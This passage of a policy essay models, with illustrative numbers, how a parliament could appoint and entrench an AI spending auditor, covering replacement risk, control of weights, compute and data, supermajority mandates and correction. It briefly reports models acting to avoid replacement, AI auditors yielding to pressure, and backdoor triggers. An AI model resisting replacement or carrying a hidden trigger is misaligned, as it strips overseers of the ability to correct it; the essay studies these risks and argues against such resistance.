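Parliament could treat silence as misconduct and take the deposit whenever the auditor missed an unlawful withholding. This would encourage reporting, though somebody else would have to discover what the auditor had missed. The auditor would still have no reason to keep fighting after filing its report.

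To make contesting worthwhile, the auditor's reward must rise with parliament's independence. One rough measure of that independence is how much of the withheld money is restored to the purposes parliament approved. Let *E* be the amount withheld, in millions, *p* the chance that contesting will restore it, *r* the reward per million restored, and *c* the cost to the auditor. The auditor expects to gain by contesting when *prE* is greater than *c*. With *E* at 200, *p* at 0.3 and *c* at 6, *r* must be more than 0.1. The deposit does not affect this calculation, because an honest auditor keeps it whether it contests or not.

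A reward for every million restored would tempt the auditor to contest lawful delays. It should therefore be paid only after a court or another outside body confirms the breach, and the auditor should be penalized for unfounded claims. The reward also has to apply only to claims within parliament's powers. Otherwise the auditor would gain by helping parliament encroach on the government or the courts.

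The executive must not set the reward, for the same reason that Madison wanted to keep the legislature from cutting judges' pay. A ministry that controlled *r* could reduce it to zero. Control over freezes would be just as dangerous. A pocket rescission can succeed within five days, so a one-week freeze would be long enough for one to go through, even if the panel later cleared the auditor.

AgentCity protects its panel from bribery by making the members post deposits too. At the levels Ruan and Zhang recommend for real use, corrupting five of seven members would cost about 71 percent of the value of the job. That might discourage an outsider from bribing them, but a government that appointed the panel would not need to use bribes.

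Parliament's current majority should not set the reward either, because it may not want a dispute with its own government. The formula would have to be in a law that neither the ministry nor the majority could easily change, and someone independent of both would have to apply it. So even an AI official with a real stake would need a standing mandate to keep that stake tied to its office.

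## A worked design: an AI auditor for a legislature

If an AI official needs a standing mandate even when it has a stake, a legislature might drop the stake and rely on the mandate alone. Suppose a parliament appoints an AI system as its spending auditor. The system reads every payment, compares it with the approved budget, and can report to members, demand documents and go to court. Simple arithmetic helps show when the auditor would contest an encroachment and how its opponents could stop it.

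### When a human auditor would resist

A human official resists when

*p·s·V + D > C*.

*p* is the chance that resistance succeeds, *V* is the prerogative's value to the branch, and *s* is the share of that value that the official gains. *D* is the weight the official gives to duty, and *C* is what the official loses by fighting, such as a promotion. The chance of success multiplies the stake but not the duty, because an official who fights and loses gains no share of the prerogative's value but has still done their duty.

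Let *p* be 0.4, *V* 100, *D* 1 and *C* 5. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a real dispute. An official with a share of 0.05 gets 2 from the stake and 1 from duty. The total of 3 is less than *C*, so the official gives way. With a share of 0.2, the total is 9, and the official resists. The break-even share is 0.1. A member with an equal share of Congress's power would get only about 0.07 from the stake.

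Opponents can also raise *C*. The official with a share of 0.2 gives way once threats raise the personal cost from 5 to 10. *A Capture Theory of Committees* argues that someone who wants a favourable decision would rather threaten committee members than bribe them, because members respond equally to both but a threat that works never has to be carried out.

### An auditor with nothing to gain or lose

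An AI auditor without stakes has *s* = 0 and *C* = 0, so the condition becomes *D* > 0. Any positive duty makes it resist, however small the chance of winning. Nobody can intimidate it, because a threat works by raising a personal cost that it doesn't have.

Both zeros are assumptions. In Anthropic's experiments some models acted to avoid replacement, so a threat to replace such a model might give it a personal stake. Wang's AI auditors sometimes yielded to a superior who offered no evidence and made no threat, as if pressure had weakened their sense of duty. A parliament would have to test for both problems before relying on the simpler condition.

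Even if the auditor passed those tests, its duty would come from training and instructions that other people control. Opponents have to shift the balance by at least 4 to stop the human official with a total of 9. They could stop the AI auditor just by getting somebody to delete its duty, or by replacing the whole system.

### Replacement before the dispute ends

Let *r* be the chance that opponents, or a majority that wants to please them, change or replace the auditor before a dispute ends. The auditor's chance of a successful defence is (1 − *r*)*p*. If *p* is 0.4, it succeeds 12 percent of the time when *r* is 0.7 and 36 percent when *r* is 0.1. A human auditor whom nobody could remove, but who resisted in only three disputes out of ten, would also succeed 12 percent of the time. Fearlessness therefore helps little if other people can easily replace the auditor.

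If the chance of replacement is 5 percent a month, *r* reaches 46 percent after one year and 71 percent after two. A ministry could cut the auditor's chance of success from about 22 percent to 12 percent by prolonging a dispute from one year to two. In a five-day dispute over a pocket rescission, the chance of replacement at the same monthly rate is less than 1 percent, and losing access to the accounts would be a greater danger.

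The formula may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that replacement is equally likely whether the auditor is winning or losing. Opponents have more reason to act when they are about to lose. If *r* is 0.3, the formula gives a success rate of 28 percent, but the rate would be only 10 percent if every replacement happened in a case the auditor would otherwise have won.

### Too many disputes

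Having something to lose discourages people from fighting over trifles. An AI auditor with nothing to lose might sue over a payment that arrived two days late. Parliament must therefore set a threshold, such as *p·V* > *K*, where *K* is what the branch gives up in legal fees, members' time and credibility with judges to pursue a dispute. If *K* is 5, parliament should contest a withholding only when its value exceeds 12.5.

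| Who decides | Smallest value worth contesting |
|---|---|
| Human official with a share of 0.05 | just over 200 |
| Human official with a share of 0.2 | just over 50 |
| Parliament, counting its own costs | just over 12.5 |
| AI auditor with no threshold | anything above 0 |

With these numbers, both human officials would ignore encroachments that parliament ought to contest. The AI auditor would contest too many, which could be more expensive. Suppose it finds 1,000 irregularities in a year, of which 20 are worth 100 each and 980 are worth 1 each. Parliament can expect to gain 700 after costs from contesting the large ones and to lose about 4,500 from contesting the small ones.

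A ministry that knew the threshold could stay below it, for example with ten withholdings worth 12 each, or 120 in total, so the auditor should add up related withholdings over the year. The threshold should apply only to expensive measures such as lawsuits and subpoenas. Smaller irregularities can still go in a published list, which costs parliament almost nothing and lets members decide for themselves whether they matter.

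Whoever sets *K* can quietly disable the auditor without changing its duty to defend the budget. If a majority raised *K* from 5 to 45, the auditor would no longer contest even a withholding worth 100, because the expected gain is only 40.

Parliament would do better to leave the risk of replacement, *r*, out of the auditor's threshold for contesting. If the auditor contested only when (1 − *r*)*pV* > *K*, then at an *r* of 0.7 it would ignore anything worth less than about 42, and opponents could make it back down by threatening to replace it. With *r* left out, parliament would have to accept that the auditor will sometimes be replaced before it finishes a dispute.

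### Madison's rules as controls over software

In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison set rules for appointment, pay and tenure. For an AI auditor, the equivalent rules cover who controls the model, its computing budget, its data, its instructions and its updates.

| Madison's concern | Control over an AI auditor | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choice of model | Nomination by all parties, approval by a large majority |
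| Pay | Computing budget | A guaranteed minimum based on workload |
| Constitutional means | Access to data | A legal right to read the accounts directly |
| Tenure | Instructions and updates | A protected mandate and outside tests |

Opponents need only one of these five controls to stop the auditor. If each gave them an independent 10 percent chance of success during a dispute, *r* would be 41 percent. To keep *r* near 10 percent, parliament would have to hold each risk to about 2 percent. Even if parliament secured four controls perfectly, *r* would still be 70 percent if the fifth carried a 70 percent risk.

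A legislature could choose the model for its AI auditor by the rules South Africa uses to choose its Auditor-General. Under the South African constitution, as reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 9*, a candidate is nominated by a committee that represents every party in the National Assembly proportionally. At least 60 percent of the Assembly's members must approve the candidate, and the president must then appoint that person. Trump's nominee for Comptroller General was not chosen through a process like this.

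Parliament would also need its own copy of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, on computers it controls. A Lawfare article warns that weights and data centres are easier to bring under central control than a human workforce. A ministry that hosted its own auditor could alter it or switch it off. Holding the weights would not rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the system misbehave in certain conditions. The article leaves open how Congress could be confident that there is none.

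Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist No. 79* that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". An AI auditor short of computing power would still try to do its duty, but it would read fewer payments. A budget fixed in money could become too small as the number of payments grew, so the law should instead guarantee enough computing power to read every payment within, say, a day.

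The auditor should not depend on a ministry's goodwill for data. It could read the treasury's payment system directly and check the payments against the central bank's records. If a ministry cut the connection, even for maintenance, members should automatically receive a notice. Secret spending is harder to audit, because parliament may not be entitled to see all of it. Lawfare asks whether an AI system could audit the executive's own AI without revealing sensitive information. Such an audit might also allow some oversight of secret programmes.

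The committee chair could still give the auditor daily instructions, but only to add work. The chair could validly order it to look into school contracts, for example, but not to stop looking into the army. The chair should comment on findings in writing and in public, so that other members can see any attempt to wear the auditor down.

The version of the auditor that opens a case could stay with it to the end, apart from security repairs, while a newer version takes new cases. Opponents would then gain less by pressing for an upgrade in the middle of a lawsuit. If Parliament instead banned all updates during disputes, the auditor would soon be running obsolete software, because a busy auditor always has some dispute open.

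### Live instruction compared with a standing mandate

Besley and Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) models how far a sense of mission can replace personal reward. A worker chooses how much effort to put into a project. More effort makes success more likely but is a greater burden on the worker. The employer values success at *π*, and the worker, who may share the employer's mission, values it at *θ*. When the employer values success more than the worker does and the worker has no better offer elsewhere, the best bonus is (*π* − *θ*)/2 and the worker's effort is (*π* + *θ*)/2.

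With *π* at 0.5, raising *θ* from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts the best bonus from 0.2 to 0.1 but increases effort from 0.3 to 0.4. This supports the idea that an auditor with a strong enough duty needs no personal stake. However, Besley and Ghatak's workers already have their motivation and choose employers who share it. An AI auditor cannot choose its employer, so parliament would have to give it that duty.

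Besley and Ghatak also argue that when an election puts someone with a different mission in charge of a public body, its staff become less productive until people who share the new mission replace them. Besley and Ghatak therefore suggest that it may be efficient for officials to change with the government.

That may be true of a ministry that has to carry out a new programme. In an audit office, slow adjustment is useful. Staff who joined to protect the budget may keep protecting it under a chair who wants them to stop, whereas an AI auditor under live instruction would adjust at once.

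A standing mandate would not change when the chair does. But if a simple majority could repeal it, a party that wanted to avoid a dispute with its own president might well do so, and *r* could be close to 0.7. Requiring two thirds of the members to approve a repeal would usually give the opposition a veto and might bring *r* down towards 0.1.

A majority might accept such a limit on itself. In *Supermajority voting rules*, Dal Bó studies policymakers who benefit from making a commitment but are later tempted to break it, as central bankers may be when they promise low inflation. He finds that a well-chosen supermajority rule lets a committee keep its commitment and still respond to surprises. In his model, members voting by simple majority adopt a supermajority rule. Legislators face a similar temptation if they want parliament to control spending in general but not in a particular dispute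 with their own party's leader.

### Making the mandate last

Levinson identifies two conditions for a lasting political commitment. The people who hold a power must have reason to use it as intended (incentive compatibility), and the arrangement that gives them the power must be hard to overturn (institutional stability). The auditor's duty is meant to meet the first condition, and a low *r* is meant to meet the second. The second matters because a majority willing to break a spending rule may be just as willing to abolish the office that guards it. Levinson complains that Madison, like many modern social scientists, never explained how this condition would be met.

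The law may not allow parliament to protect the office with an ordinary statute. Levinson notes that many American constitutional theorists think it would be unconstitutional and undemocratic for Congress to pass a statute that only a supermajority could repeal. South Africa avoids this problem by putting the protection in its constitution. According to ICT Policy Africa, the Assembly can remove the Auditor-General only by a two-thirds vote, and only after a committee finds misconduct, incapacity or incompetence.

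Levinson argues that formal protection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to last, because politicians can ignore or reinterpret a protected rule they dislike, while some ordinary laws survive because repealing them would be too damaging. In 1801 the outgoing Federalist Party tried to entrench itself in the US courts, partly through that year's Judiciary Act. Thomas Jefferson's party promptly repealed the act and began impeaching Federalist judges. If a party created an AI auditor in its last weeks in power, its successors would probably treat the auditor the same way.

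Parliament could do better by passing the mandate well before it takes effect, for example with two elections in between. Neither party would then know which of them would be in government when the auditor started work. Levinson expects this kind of uncertainty to make people judge an institution less by their immediate interests. Parties that expect to take turns in power may also avoid interfering with an independent body, because each will need it when out of office.

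He also argues that institutions are harder to abolish when they produce many different benefits. Parliament could let the auditor's system trace late payments to schools and hospitals in members' districts. A member who disliked one lawsuit would then hesitate to shut the whole system down. This would work only if the services were hard to separate, since a hostile majority would otherwise keep the payment tracing and abolish the audits.

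### Correcting a mandate that is wrong

The serious objection is that a hard-to-change mandate is also hard to correct. The original text might define encroachment too broadly, or training might have given the model a bias that nobody noticed. A party with a temporary two-thirds majority might also write its own policy into the mandate and bind its successors to it.

Hungary shows how hard it can be to undo entrenched choices. In July 2026 its parliament passed an amendment to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom critics saw as a loyalist of former prime minister Viktor Orbán (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) describes new prime minister Péter Magyar's dismissal of Sulyok and Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court, as dangerous but necessary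 for the rule of law.

Amending Hungary's constitution takes the votes of two thirds of all members of parliament. The reformers could not have used this method without that majority, and any government that has it could use the method just as easily against an honest auditor. A supermajority rule therefore protects an AI auditor from most governments but not the most powerful ones, and it may leave a weaker government unable to repair a bad mandate.

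The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how much this risk matters. A standing mandate lowers *r* from 0.7 to 0.1, which raises the expected value of defending a prerogative worth 100 from 12 to 36. If there is one such dispute, and a 10 percent chance that the mandate contains a serious fault that parliament cannot correct in time, the mandate is still worth having as long as the fault would do less than 240 in damage. An auditor that wrongly froze hospital payments for months could easily do more, so it should not have the power to block payments by itself, and parliament needs a quick way to correct the mandate.

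Requiring a two-thirds vote for every repair would be slow and would let the opposition demand something in return for its votes. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* analyses a rule that requires a supermajority to run a deficit. The rule can improve on both a strict deficit limit and no limit, but when the current majority is large, bargaining over the extra votes can distort spending and leave society worse off. An opposition could similarly refuse to fix a faulty auditor until it got money for an unrelated project.

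Parliament could reduce these problems by protecting the auditor's duty more strongly than its software. Changing what the auditor must report and contest would require a two-thirds majority. Correcting an error would require only a simple majority, once an outside body had shown that the auditor failed a published test. The corrected version would also have to detect the violations that courts had already confirmed, which would make it harder to disguise a weaker auditor as a repair. Caputo proposes a similar principle for courts, which he calls "deference to audit". Judges would give more weight to whether an agency had tested its AI against set standards than to the agency's claim to expertise.

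In an emergency, the speaker of parliament could immediately suspend one of the auditor's actions. Human staff would have to take over the case the same day, so that the suspension did not itself decide the dispute. The speaker would have to publish the reasons, and the suspension would end after a few days unless the outside body confirmed a fault.

None of this requires the auditor to resist correction. It should stop if two thirds of the members lawfully repealed its mandate. If a chair tried to repeal it alone, the auditor should decline the order and report it, but do nothing more to protect itself. The design is therefore compatible with the limits Anthropic sets on Claude's resistance.

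The outside testers would then become an obvious target because, unlike the auditor, they would have careers and reputations that a government could threaten. *A Capture Theory of Committees* predicts that, where threats are possible, the best response is either to make a committee larger or to spend money shielding its members from outside influence. Parliament could do both by having the majority and the opposition each choose half of a large testing panel and by denying the government control over the testers' pay and future appointments.
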